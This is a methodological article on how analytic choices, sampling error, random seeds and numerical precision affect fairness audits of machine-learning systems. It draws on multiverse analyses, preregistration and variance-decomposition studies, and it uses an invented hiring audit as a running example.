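But researchers often disagree about which options are poor. The study on teenagers had found at most a small association between technology use and well-being. Twenge and colleagues doubted some of the study's choices, ran a specification curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain decisions to be common, because social scientists often don't know the causal structure behind their data. They also warn that researchers may decide which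 analyses count as equivalent after seeing which ones support their conclusion.

In the guide by Short and colleagues, researchers first collect the pipelines that are individually defensible, then judge separately whether those pipelines are equivalent. Whether they remove non-equivalent pipelines depends on their purpose. They should keep the whole defensible set if they want to find out why published results disagree, because other researchers use those pipelines. If they want to find out whether a particular effect is robust, as in the employer's audit, they may need to keep only pipelines that are equivalent on a stated criterion.

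Short and colleagues allow researchers to use the data to check whether pipelines are equivalent, meaning that they score similarly enough on the criterion. The criterion should concern the quality of the analysis, such as how accurately it measures group membership. If an auditor used the fairness gap instead, the check would remove every pipeline that disagreed with the rest, and the remaining pipelines would look robust only because of that removal.

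### Merging groups, dropping groups and changing the target

Merging Groups B and C is a non-equivalent option for the employer's claim, because the claim is about each group separately. The merged selection rate mostly reflects Group B, so it is not a more precise estimate of C's rate, even though precision is the usual reason given for merging a group with only 25 members. The auditor can keep C separate, report how uncertain its rate is and collect more data.

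Other mergers are harder to classify. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) used US census data with nine racial categories, three of which cover American Indians and Alaska Natives. Combining those three might be reasonable for a claim about Indigenous people as a whole, but it could hide a difference between the three groups. This is an uncertain decision, and an auditor can report the result with the categories combined and with them separate.

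Dropping C from the evaluation is also non-equivalent, even though New York City's rules let auditors exclude a category this small, because the claim covers everyone who applies. A developer might defend dropping C from the training data, for example on privacy grounds, but would then have particular reason to test the system on C. If the developer drops C from both, the evaluation can't detect any harm to its members.

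The target variable is what the model learns to predict, and it often stands in for something nobody can measure directly. An employer that wants good workers might train a model to predict supervisors' ratings or whether people stay for a year. Supervisors may be biased, and people leave jobs for reasons unrelated to their work, so models trained on the two targets can be wrong about different groups. The targets count as non-equivalent measures unless the employer has evidence that both track good work equally well.

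Changing the target can also affect the metrics differently. If the software is already finished, its decisions stay the same. The demographic parity gap doesn't change, because it depends only on who was selected, but the equalized odds gap can, because a new target changes who counts as qualified. If the developer retrains the model on the new target, both gaps can change.

The choice between similar targets can be somewhat arbitrary. In Adult, a widely used dataset drawn from the US census, the target is whether a person earns more than $50,000. For a claim about high earners in general, a cut-off of $45,000 might work just as well, so the analyst could vary it. But if the claim is about who qualifies for a benefit programme with a legal limit of $50,000, only that cut-off is suitable.

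### Asking the public

Many of these judgements involve values as well as statistics, which is a reason to consult people outside the development team. Simson and colleagues asked members of the public to make eight decisions for the health-insurance prediction task from *One Model Many Scores*. Four were design decisions: which racial groups to leave out of the training data, whether to use race and sex as inputs, how to code income, and whether to prefer a simple or a complex model.

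The other four decisions were about evaluation. Participants chose which population to test on, whether to compare all groups or only the majority with everyone else, and whether to exclude from the test any groups they had excluded from training. They also chose whether to compare sensitivity (the true-positive rate) or precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) across groups.

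The researchers preregistered the study and recruited through a music-themed citizen-science website. Participants first played a game in which they guessed whether songs were AI-generated. They then read a short explanation of each decision and could say they didn't understand it, decline to answer or suggest another option. The analysis covered 534 sessions from 517 people.

For every decision, fewer than 10% of participants said they didn't understand the description, although many skipped questions. About half kept all nine racial groups in the training data, out of 511 possible combinations of groups. The most popular evaluation strategy kept the groups separate and tested on the whole population. Participants did better here than the COMPAS literature, where almost every paper dropped or merged groups. Participants split almost evenly between sensitivity and precision.

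Simson and colleagues also trained all 16,352 models that the four design decisions could produce. The models that participants favoured tended to perform well and have small gaps, and the most popular one was close to the best available trade-off.

The second most popular choice of training data was to include only White people. The wording of the introduction may have encouraged this, and the study did not check in detail whether participants understood the consequences. Participants were also slightly more likely to include groups they belonged to. The sample was self-selected and mostly from Western countries, and the system was hypothetical, so nobody was deciding about their own benefits.

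A simple vote could let a majority exclude a minority. Simson and colleagues suggest letting members of the public rule out options they find unacceptable, with developers choosing among the rest. This process can't settle whether two pipelines are statistically equivalent, and a popular option still has to fit the claim.

### What preregistration fixes

A list of options offers little protection if the analyst can revise it after seeing the results. Preregistration prevents undisclosed revision by putting a dated plan on the public record. The plan usually fixes the hypotheses, the data, the rules for excluding cases, the metrics and the analysis. Short and colleagues cite evidence that preregistration can reduce p-hacking when it includes a detailed analysis plan.

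Fixing the plan in advance is a practice from hypothesis testing, where a researcher can often specify the whole analysis before collecting data. But a developer building a predictive model can't name the final model in advance, because the purpose of the work is to find it by trying many models, looking at their mistakes and adjusting them. The usual safeguard is to test the chosen model on fresh data.

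A plan for predictive work can fix the procedure instead of the model. The developer might list the types of model to try and commit to choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap among those within one percentage point of the best accuracy. The plan should also specify how the developer will score the chosen model, and that they will use the test data only once. An audit of a finished system is closer to a conventional hypothesis test because the model no longer changes, so the auditor can register nearly the entire analysis.

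On 29 October 2026, before running any model, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) registered *Qistas*, a protocol for testing how language models treat regional and religious groups in Iraq. They knew of no earlier fairness benchmark for language models that had published its hypotheses in advance.

Many of the tests use pairs of requests that are identical except for the group they mention. The plan contains four hypotheses:

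1. Models refuse requests in Iraqi Arabic more often than the same requests in standard Arabic.
2. Models refuse requests about one group more often than matching requests about another.
3. The difference in refusals between groups is larger in Iraqi Arabic.
4. When a question about two people has no answer in the text and the model names one of them anyway, it names the person who fits a stereotype more than half the time.

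The fourth hypothesis shows why it helps to fix details early. Each question has three possible answers: the first person, the second person, or "cannot be determined". A model that always names a person, and picks which one at random, gives the stereotyped answer half the time. It would look prejudiced if an analyst compared that rate with one-third, the rate for guessing at random among all three answers, but not if the baseline were one-half. Alseelawi and Aljumaily chose one-half in advance, counting only the cases where the model names someone, so they can't switch baselines later without disclosing it.

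The plan also has rules for unreliable results. The authors will run the full test twice on each model, and a hypothesis counts as supported only if both runs give a significant result after correction for multiple tests. A model that scores below 80% on versions of the questions with a clear answer gets no verdict on stereotyping. The authors will record any departure from the plan in a public log, with its date, reason and effect. They left out a hypothesis about answer quality because they hadn't yet written the scoring guide.

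*Qistas* left some influential choices open at registration. The authors had written 201 test items, fewer than they planned, and will add the final set and the list of models in a dated addendum before the first run. The test of refusals will detect only strong asymmetries. If a model treats the two requests differently in 15 of 50 pairs, the refusals must fall on the same side in about 84% of those pairs for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. Both authors disclose that they belong to the team building Iraq's national language model, which may later be evaluated with the protocol, and they give this as a reason for binding themselves in advance. *Qistas* has no results yet, so it shows that detailed registration is feasible for a fairness test, but not that it improves the conclusions.

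### One justified analysis or many

Some methodologists would rather justify one analysis properly. Steegen and colleagues themselves wrote that reporting a single analysis would not be a problem if its choices were sound and justifiable. If one option is clearly best, running worse ones adds error, as Del Giudice and Gangestad's arithmetic shows. Better data can also make a choice unnecessary. Rohrer and colleagues note that Steegen's original example, a study of fertility and political attitudes, used ambiguous questions about relationship status, and that asking a clearer question would have been better than coding the answers in several ways. They see multiverse analysis as valuable mainly for criticism and reflection, and urge researchers not to take it too seriously.

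Registering a single analysis in advance shows that the analyst didn't pick the result, but it doesn't show what other defensible choices would have given. If the employer had registered the merger of B and C before seeing any data, the impact ratio of 0.835 would be an honest result, but readers still wouldn't know that keeping the groups apart gives 0.60. The second run in *Qistas* doesn't show the effect of other choices either, because it repeats the same analysis on the same items.

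An analyst can choose the contents of a multiverse after the fact. Short and colleagues point out that analysts who haven't registered their list of pipelines can omit those with unfavourable results, or fill the list from the start with pipelines likely to give the answer they want. Rohrer and colleagues add that researchers may leave out an entire multiverse if it doesn't support their conclusion. A curve with hundreds of specifications can therefore be as selective as a single reported result, while being more persuasive to readers.

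Registering the multiverse addresses both problems. The analyst commits to a list of options before computing anything, and readers see the result of every one. Short and colleagues recommend recording how the researchers found the options, why they included or excluded each one, and how they will interpret the results. The plan doesn't have to describe every universe separately. *One Model Many Scores* produced its 61,440 universes by combining a much shorter list of decisions.

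The employer's plan could be small because the claim concerns a finished version of the software, so the design decisions stay fixed and only evaluation decisions vary. The auditor might include or exclude people who withdrew, count repeat applicants by their first or latest application, and place people who report two groups in both groups or only in the smaller one. These three choices give $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ universes. The plan would list merging B and C as an excluded option, with the reason. It could state that the employer will make the claim only if the lowest ratio is at least 0.8 in all eight universes, and will otherwise report which decisions change the answer. Any uncertain options would go in a separate analysis labelled exploratory.

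Registration won't make experts agree on the list of options. Twenge and colleagues could have objected to the choices in the study of teenagers even if those choices had been registered. But a public plan lets critics object before anyone knows which side the results will favour.

A plan's registration date also proves little if the data already existed by then. Dozens of papers have reported fairness results on COMPAS, so a researcher who registers a new analysis of it may already know which options give small gaps. The employer can avoid this by registering its plan now and using it to analyze data from people who apply in 2027.

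## Measuring sampling error and run-to-run variation first

In 2027 the employer's auditor will compute the lowest impact ratio in eight universes, and the answers will probably differ. The auditor also needs to know how much the ratio varies when the analysis stays the same. Some of that variation comes from the sample of people, and some from random numbers in the pipeline. Suppose the eight ratios range from 0.78 to 0.84, so that the way of counting repeat applicants, or some other choice, determines whether the computed ratio reaches 0.8. If a different year's applicants would typically move the ratio by 0.10 in any one universe, the software's long-run ratio could be on either side of 0.8 whichever analysis is right.

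### The uncertainty of a single gap

Take two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ members and observed selection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The variance of each rate, which measures how much it would differ from sample to sample, is about $v_i = p_i(1-p_i)/n_i$ for group $i$. The standard error of the difference between the rates is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{v_1 + v_2},$$

and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. The invented audit gives these results:

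| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus C | 0.16 | 0.087 | −0.01 to 0.33 |
| A minus B | 0.06 | 0.028 | 0.005 to 0.115 |

The larger gap is less certain. The data are compatible with no difference between A and C, and also with a difference twice the observed one. Group C's 25 members account for 97% of the variance, so collecting more data on Group A would barely narrow the interval. The auditor would need about 440 members of C to narrow it to 0.05 on either side at these rates.

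Impact ratios are uncertain too. The usual method, which works on the logarithm of the ratio, gives an interval of 0.30 to 1.21 for C's ratio of 0.60, and 0.73 to 0.99 for B's ratio of 0.85. C fails the four-fifths rule and B passes it, but both intervals include the rule's threshold of 0.8, so either result could change with another sample.

The formula is rough for a group as small as C because it assumes that the estimated rate follows a bell curve. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives an interval of −0.04 to 0.29 for the gap between A and C. The auditor knows the selection rates of the 1,425 applicants exactly, but the employer needs these intervals to make a claim about other applicants. The intervals account only for sampling error, and a change in the kind of people who apply could move the rates further.

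### Gaps across many small groups

The standard error formula applies to two groups that the auditor named before seeing the rates. A demographic parity gap instead compares whichever two groups turn out to have the extreme rates. The highest observed rate tends to belong to a group that had good luck in the sample, and the lowest to a group that had bad luck. If $p_g$ is the true rate of group $g$ and $\hat p_g$ its observed rate, then on average

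$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_g \hat p_g - \min_g \hat p_g\big] \;\ge\; \max_g p_g - \min_g p_g .$$

The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks as they get larger. The following table shows the average gap when every group has the same true selection rate of 0.40, so that the true gap is zero:

| Number of groups | 100 people in each | 1,000 people in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.114 | 0.036 |
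| 12 | 0.160 | 0.050 |

With twelve groups of 100, chance alone produces an average gap as large as the one in the invented audit. Twelve is realistic, since the median test set in Tomar's audits had twelve combinations of race and sex with at least 25 people, out of 18 possible. Merging groups reduces the gap produced by chance but can hide a real difference, so an auditor who uses fine categories should report how large a gap chance would produce.

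A bootstrap gives a suitable interval when the data determine which groups to compare. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, then recomputes every group's rate, picks the highest and lowest again, and records the gap. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded gaps form the interval. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026), a study of how computer arithmetic affects fairness audits, uses this procedure. Fixing the extreme groups at the start would leave the uncertainty about which groups are extreme out of the interval.

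Resampling has to match the way the data arose. One of Zhang and Chu's datasets contained 19,938 hospital stays by 13,998 patients, and stays by the same patient resemble each other. Resampling patients instead of stays made the intervals up to 1.7 times as wide.

Bootstrapping doesn't remove the upward bias in the observed gap, because each resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. The resampled gaps therefore tend to be larger than the observed gap, and their average excess over it is a rough estimate of the bias.

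The bootstrap can also fail badly in very small groups. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied an early warning system that predicts which college students will finish their programmes. The test data included 42 students in an "unknown gender" category, of whom 18 succeeded. The model identified 12 of the 18, a true-positive rate of 0.67, with a bootstrap interval from 0.43 to 0.88. After one adjustment method changed the predictions, it identified all 18, and the interval ran from 1.00 to 1.00 because resampling 18 correct predictions can only produce more correct predictions. An exact binomial interval would start at about 0.81.

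### Retraining the same model

Whether training randomness matters depends on the claim. The employer's claim is about version 3 of its software, which is already trained, so variation between seeds doesn't affect it. But a researcher who claims that a training method produces fair models needs to know what other seeds would have produced, and so does an employer that retrains its software every few months and keeps citing the old audit.

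Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, examined models that make predictions from hospital records. Even when different random seeds gave similar overall performance, performance for demographic subgroups varied substantially. They found no sign that better overall performance came at the expense of subgroups. They also warned that intersections of groups were often too small for precise estimates, so some of the apparent disparities were uncertain.

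*Your fairness may vary* (2021) reports a similar pattern in classifiers that detect toxic text. For one large language model, the equalized odds gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 across runs that differed only in the seed used in the final stage of training. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the variation in fairness.

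Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. A neural network starts with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training then makes many passes, called epochs, through the data, in small batches and in a new random order each time. Ganesh and colleagues trained small networks to predict whether people earn a high income, 50 times varying only the starting weights and 50 times varying only the order of the data. They measured the average of the differences between women and men in true-positive and false-positive rates.

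Across epochs, the fairness scores of runs that shared the same data order had an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs that shared only their starting weights. The difference was almost the same on two other prediction tasks. Nearly all the variation therefore came from the order of the data, and the most recent batches had most of the influence. When Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 partly trained versions with different histories and trained them further on the same sequence of batches, the models' fairness scores converged within a single epoch.

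High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and the share of them whose predictions changed between epochs was nearly twice that of any other group. An audit of a small group therefore has to deal with both a small sample and unstable predictions.

Because recent batches influence fairness scores, researchers may be able to estimate run-to-run variation without retraining the model. Ganesh and colleagues compared fairness scores from the ends of 200 separate runs with scores from epochs 100 to 300 of one run. The two distributions were very similar, and their cumulative shares never differed by more than 0.07. Saving 50 versions of a model from one run could therefore replace 50 runs. However, the networks had only one hidden layer. Every run also used the same split between training and test data, so the shortcut doesn't measure the effect of drawing different people. A developer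 could also abuse the influence of recent batches by choosing the order of the data in a single extra epoch, making the fairness gap much smaller or larger with little effect on overall performance.

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee an identical model either. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* examined five baseline models and 22 techniques for reducing bias, and found fairness differences of up to 12.6% between runs with the same seed, data, software and hardware. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. Training can amplify those differences over many steps.

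Unstable predictions also affect individuals in ways that group metrics don't reveal. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, considered what would happen if a developer trained many models on resampled versions of the same data. Suppose that $B_1$ of $B$ models grant a person's application and $B_0$ refuse it. Self-consistency is the chance that two models picked at random agree about that person:

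$$\text{SC} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)} .$$

If 100 models split 99 to 1 on a decision, self-consistency is 0.98. If they split evenly, it is 0.495, and the decision depends on which model the developer kept. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that covers the same research, describes a remedy that combines several models and makes no decision when they disagree too much. Someone must then decide those cases another way. If the auditor computes the fairness metric only for people who received a decision, it leaves out the people on whom the models disagreed most.

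### The seed floor

An auditor often wants to know how often a conclusion changes, as well as how far a number moves. The seed floor answers this. With conclusions $c_1, \dots, c_S$ from $S$ runs that differ only in their seed, it is the share of pairs that disagree:

$$\text{seed floor} = \frac{2}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\{c_i \ne c_j\}.$$

If four of five retrained models pass the four-fifths rule and one fails, four of the ten pairs of models disagree, so the floor is a disagreement rate of 0.4. A change in the analysis that reverses the verdict 30% of the time would then be unremarkable, because retraining alone produces more disagreement than that. But reruns on the same test data measure only the pipeline's randomness. They don't capture sampling error, because the test data contain the same people in Group C however many times the model is retrained.

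Tomar's study shows how much this baseline can change the interpretation of a result. Tomar tested whether an audit's recommendation is still sound when some records lack race and sex. Each audit compared ordinary training with four methods for improving fairness and recommended one of the five. Tomar used four prediction tasks based on US census surveys, 28 ways of splitting the data for each task, and five seeds. Each of four criteria, such as the smallest demographic parity gap, produced its own recommendation. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods, in ten patterns, but kept the full labels for measuring the outcome.

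When Tomar compared complete-label audits that differed only in their seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of pairs. It changed less often, in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons, between an audit with missing labels and the same audit with complete labels. Without the seed comparison, the 37.3% figure would suggest that missing data makes audits unreliable. Two audits that each picked one of the five options at random would disagree 80% of the time.

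These percentages show that hiding labels disturbed the recommendation less than repeating the whole audit did, but not that missing labels are harmless. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because audits with and without missing labels used the same people, whereas a new seed also changed the sample. The main models were logistic regressions whose starting point never varied, so the 53.8% measures the instability of a complete rerun, and much of it may be sampling error. Tomar notes that a rerun on the same people would give a lower floor, and some patterns of missing labels might then exceed it.

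The floor also depended heavily on the criterion. Recommendations changed in 33.6% of reruns when based on the demographic parity gap and in 66.7% when based on the equalized odds gap with a limit on lost accuracy, so an auditor can't use a floor computed for another metric. The type of model also mattered. Hiding 20% of the labels changed 30.4% of recommendations with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and 20.1% with logistic regression.

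In one setting, with no labels at all, recommendations changed 60.2% of the time, which exceeded the floor. But two of the fairness methods do nothing without labels, so they produced the same model as ordinary training. An alphabetical rule broke the ties, so a recommendation could count as changed when only the model's name differed. After Tomar treated identical models as one option, the rate fell to 43.7%. Many of the other changes were between options that scored almost the same. When Tomar counted only cases in which each audit's top choice led by at least one percentage point, missing labels changed the recommendation 18.1% of the time. That figure is not comparable with 53.8%, which includes close cases.

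Tomar applied the same approach to a different risk, that a method narrows the gap by race or by sex but makes things worse for some combination of the two. This happened in 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed a gap. It also happened in 55.0% of the cases where the gap narrowed only because ordinary training was rerun with a new seed. Most of the difference between these rates came from one method, which sets a separate threshold for each group to equalize error rates. When that method narrowed a gap, it made things worse for some combination of race and sex 94.2% of the time.

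But very few of those results would have led to a recommendation, because the method usually lost too much accuracy. Among the 256 cases that stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training, the rate was 61.7%, and its interval of 53.5% to 70.1% includes the baseline. The harm also did not fall mainly on one subgroup. Average accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-off subgroup both fell by 13.3 points. When Tomar tracked each subgroup separately, the hardest-hit one typically lost 7.6 points more than the population. That figure is inflated because it uses the largest loss among a dozen small groups, and two runs of ordinary training already differed by 5.6 points on this measure.

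One change did occur more often than it did between ordinary reruns. When the accuracy of the worst-off subgroup fell, the separate-threshold method changed which subgroup was worst off 73.4% of the time, compared with 58.4% between reruns.

### When seeds hardly matter

In some pipelines, changing the random seed has almost no effect on the results. McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of adjusting the early warning system's predictions without retraining it, using 42,138 student records from a college in Ontario. They reran one method, which corrects predictions that appear biased against a disadvantaged group, with 20 seeds. Every metric for gender and for domestic and international students was identical in all 20 runs. Only the false-positive rate for 778 students of unknown age varied, by at most 0.005.

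The results were stable across seeds because the main model was already fixed and the seed affected only a logistic regression used for the corrections. That regression tends to reach nearly the same solution from any starting point. The method also chose the disadvantaged group by counting students, which involves no randomness.

The result was the same with all 20 random seeds, but it was a bad one. The method treated international students as disadvantaged because they were the smaller group, although the model already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students. In every run, all 706 corrections were to predictions for international students. The share of unsuccessful international students who were wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%, which would have left more struggling students without an offer of help. When McConvey and colleagues instead defined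 the disadvantaged group as the one with the lower rate of predicted success, the method changed no predictions. The choice of definition therefore affected the results much more than the choice of seed did.

### The same model with different arithmetic

A finished model can still give different answers on different computers. Programs store numbers to a limited precision, and developers often choose coarser formats because they run faster. On one graphics processor (GPU), Zhang and Chu found that strict 32-bit arithmetic took more than four times as long as a common faster setting. If a person's score is $s$, the threshold is $t$ and the rounding error is $\delta$, the decision can change only when

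$$|s - t| \le |\delta| .$$

Rounding therefore affects people whose scores are already close to the threshold.

Zhang and Chu tested this with data on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. They ran three conventional types of model and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters, on hardware from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. Some comparisons kept the stored model identical and changed only how the processor rounded its calculations. Others used the 16-bit and 8-bit configurations that companies commonly deploy. Those configurations can also round the model's weights or use different software, so arithmetic may not be the only cause of their effects.

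Changing only the arithmetic had small effects. Strict 32-bit calculation changed none of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions on any of three GPUs. The faster setting changed 41 decisions on one NVIDIA GPU and 39 on another, but only 22 decisions changed on both, so the GPU affected which people received a different decision.

But the arithmetic changes altered no verdict under the tests that Zhang and Chu had specified in advance. There were 84 verdicts for each language model and 144 for the conventional models, including whether a gap was at most 0.05, whether it was statistically significant and whether the system met the four-fifths rule. The only verdict that changed was in a later analysis that weighted the census records to represent California's population. There, a gap of 0.04999 rose just above the 0.05 limit, to 0.0501 on one GPU and 0.0503 on the other. Pineau and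 colleagues' assumption that changing computers makes a negligible difference thus held up well, except for a result almost exactly at its threshold.

The deployment configurations changed some verdicts, but none under the four-fifths rule. Zhang and Chu examined 60 verdicts on whether a gap was at most 0.05 for the smaller language model and two of the conventional types. Of these, 17 were uncertain because the 95% sampling interval already included 0.05. The configurations changed six of the uncertain verdicts and none of the other 43. For the larger language model, they changed two of the five uncertain verdicts and none of the other 15.

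Zhang and Chu devised the first of these splits after seeing the results. All six changed verdicts were also among the 17 closest to the 0.05 limit, so distance from the limit would have predicted them equally well. In one exception to the pattern, which used a different threshold chosen to select a more realistic share of people in the employment task, an 8-bit configuration reduced a gap from 0.074 to 0.046, even though the original interval of 0.065 to 0.081 lay entirely above the limit. A sampling interval is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't rule out a change caused by the configuration.

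The clearest case was the larger language model's classification of people as employed or not. Under strict 32-bit arithmetic it selected 45% of people, and the demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.0567, which failed the test. An 8-bit version selected 54%, and the gap fell to 0.0417, which passed. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit gap was 0.0541 and failed again. The lower gap came mostly from selecting more people, so it is weak evidence that the 8-bit version was fairer.

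To judge such a change, the auditor needs an interval for the change itself. Both versions scored the same people, so much of the sampling error cancels out when their gaps are compared. A paired bootstrap computes both gaps on each resample and records the difference. For the fall from 0.0567 to 0.0417, the interval was −0.024 to −0.006, so the change would probably recur in a different sample of people. Comparing separate intervals for the two gaps can miss such a change. The same applies to any two universes that use the same test data.

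Zhang and Chu also retrained a small neural network with a new seed, which puts the effects of arithmetic in perspective:

| What changed | Decisions changed per task | Verdicts changed, of 60 | Largest change in a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | at most 31 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Deployment configuration | 8 to 860 | 5 | 0.039 |
| Training seed | 1,587 to 2,594 | 6 | 0.059 |

Retraining once with a different seed changed between 3.4% and 8.0% of the decisions, depending on the task. The middle row of the table combines seven configurations, so the table probably understates how much more the seed matters.

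Cooper and colleagues argued that arbitrariness is common enough to leave fairness and accuracy metrics with little practical value. Retraining the network changed the decisions for thousands of people, which supports their concern about individuals. The results give less reason to dismiss group metrics. All six changed verdicts concerned statistical significance or equivalence, and none of the gaps crossed the 0.05 limit, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in a group's rate. But a gap that can move by 0.059 with a new seed makes it hard to compare model designs from one run each. If one design has a gap of 0.08 and another 0.04, a developer needs several runs of both to tell whether the design caused the difference.

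## Computing the result under many reasonable model designs

Even a careful comparison of two designs leaves out the other models the developer could have built. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson and colleagues trained 61,440 versions of their health-insurance classifier to find out how much ordinary design decisions change a fairness metric, and which decisions change it most.

### One task and nine decisions

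The data come from a US census survey and cover people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 a year. There are no clear guidelines for building such a system, so a developer has to settle many details alone. Simson and colleagues varied nine of them:

| Decision | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Input variables | Use all, or leave out race, sex or both | 4 |
| Racial groups in the training data | Keep all; drop the smallest; drop the two smallest; keep only the two largest; drop "some other race" | 5 |
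| Scaling of continuous variables | None, or standardised | 2 |
| Age | Exact; ten-year bands; three or four groups of equal size | 4 |
| Income | Exact; $10,000 bands; three or four groups of equal size | 4 |
| Ordered categories | Separate yes-or-no variables, or numbers in order | 2 |
| Type of model | Logistic regression, elastic net, random forest or gradient boosting | 4 |
| Split into training and test data | Purely random, or stratified by insurance status, race or both | 4 |
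| Cutoff | A score of 0.5, or treat only the lowest-scoring 10% or 25% as lacking coverage | 3 |

Stratifying a split means forcing the training and test data to contain the same proportions of some category. Every combination of options gives one universe:

$$4 \times 5 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 = 61{,}440 .$$

Some of these options are not defensible. Four of the five options for the training data drop at least one racial group, so four-fifths of the models were trained without a group that appeared in the test data.

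They scored every model on the whole test set, keeping nine racial groups separate. The equalized odds gap ranged from 0 to 1, the metric's full range. Most models had similar F1 scores, and accuracy ranged from 0.419 to 0.722. The gap had a correlation of only 0.149 with the F1 score and 0.192 with accuracy, so performance accounted for about 2% to 4% of the variation in fairness. A developer who picked the best-performing model would therefore know very little about its gap.

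### Dividing the variation among the decisions

A range from 0 to 1 doesn't tell anyone which decision to reconsider. For that, Simson and colleagues used functional analysis of variance (FANOVA), which divides the variation in the results among the decisions and their combinations. With two decisions, it writes the gap under options $a$ and $b$ as

$$f(a,b) = \mu + f_A(a) + f_B(b) + f_{AB}(a,b).$$

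Here $\mu$ is the average gap over all universes. The main effect $f_A(a)$ is the average gap of the universes that use option $a$, minus $\mu$, and $f_B(b)$ is the same for option $b$. The interaction $f_{AB}(a,b)$ is whatever remains. In a complete grid the variances of these parts add up to the total variance, so each part has an importance between 0 and 1:

$$\text{importance of } A = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_A)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}, \qquad \text{importance of } A \times B = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_{AB})}{\operatorname{Var}(f)} .$$

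Suppose the employer's developers try two ways of coding work experience and two thresholds, and get these gaps:

| | Score of at least 0.5 | Top 10% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in years | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Experience in bands | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The average gap is 0.20. Each row and each column also averages 0.20, so the two main effects are zero. But every cell lies 0.10 away from the average, which gives a variance of $0.10^2 = 0.01$, all from the interaction. An analyst who averaged over one decision to study the other would conclude that neither matters, although changing either one alone always moves the gap by 0.20. If the second row were 0.10 and 0.30, like the first, the threshold's main effect would have an importance of 1.

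The nine decisions in the health-insurance multiverse have $2^9 - 1 = 511$ main effects and interactions, three of which accounted for 77% of the variance. The method of stratifying the split had an importance of 0.375, its interaction with the cutoff 0.313, and the cutoff alone 0.081. No other effect exceeded 0.008. The interaction was strong enough to reverse a recommendation for choosing the cutoff. Treating only the lowest-scoring 10% as lacking coverage gave the least fair models when the split was stratified by insurance status, but the fairest on average with any other split.

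A decision's importance is its share of the variation in the gap, so it can be high even when the gap hardly varies. It also depends on which options are included, because adding one extreme option to a decision makes that decision look more important.

Training tens of thousands of models takes a lot of computation, so Simson and colleagues tested whether a developer could train fewer. They drew 50 random samples of the finished results at each sample size and repeated FANOVA on each sample. With 1% of the universes, about 614, the importances had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full grid, but this mostly reflects the few large effects. The rank correlation, which gives small effects equal weight, was only 0.529 and reached 0.937 with a 20% sample. A small sample is therefore enough to identify the main sources of variation but not to rank the minor ones.

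### Comparing universes directly

The FANOVA software that Simson and colleagues used trains a random forest to predict each universe's gap from its nine choices, then divides up the variance of those predictions rather than of the actual results. In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) object that an analyst with a complete multiverse already has every result, so predicting them can only add error.

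Their alternative, DECIDE, compares universes that agree on every decision except one. Let $b$ stand for the choices on all the other decisions, and $f(j,b)$ for the result when the decision of interest takes option $j$. In its basic form, DECIDE computes

$$\text{total} = \operatorname{mean}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}_j f(j,b)\big], \qquad \text{main} = \operatorname{Var}_j\big[\operatorname{mean}_b f(j,b)\big].$$

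The total effect of a decision measures how much the result varies when only that decision changes. The main effect averages over the other decisions first, which removes interactions. In the two-by-two example, changing either decision alone switches the gap between 0.10 and 0.30. Both decisions therefore have a total effect of 0.01, equal to the whole variance, and a main effect of zero. Total effects can add up to more than the variance because each interaction is counted once for every decision involved in it.

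Rewolinski and colleagues built a small test case with three yes-or-no decisions and a known answer. The first two decisions affected a model's accuracy only in combination, and switching either one always changed accuracy by 5 percentage points. Switching the third always changed it by 4 points. DECIDE ranked the first two higher, while the forest-based FANOVA scored the third well above them, even when it counted interactions. Each tree in the forest trains on a random sample that omits some universes, and its predictions for those universes are closer to the average, which makes interactions look weaker.

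This probably matters less for the health-insurance results, because Simson's forest was trained on 61,440 universes. The test case had only eight, so omitting a few was a large loss. On real multiverses, the two methods often agreed when both included interactions. In the hurricane-names study, for example, both ranked the decision to take the logarithm of storm damage third of seven. It ranked last by main effect alone, so it mattered only in combination with other choices. However, none of the five case studies used a fairness metric.

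DECIDE also requires the complete grid. For a decision with four options, each universe has three alternatives. In a random 1% sample, each alternative has about a 1% chance of being present, so almost no comparisons are possible. Someone who can compute only a sample still needs a predictive model or a carefully designed subset.

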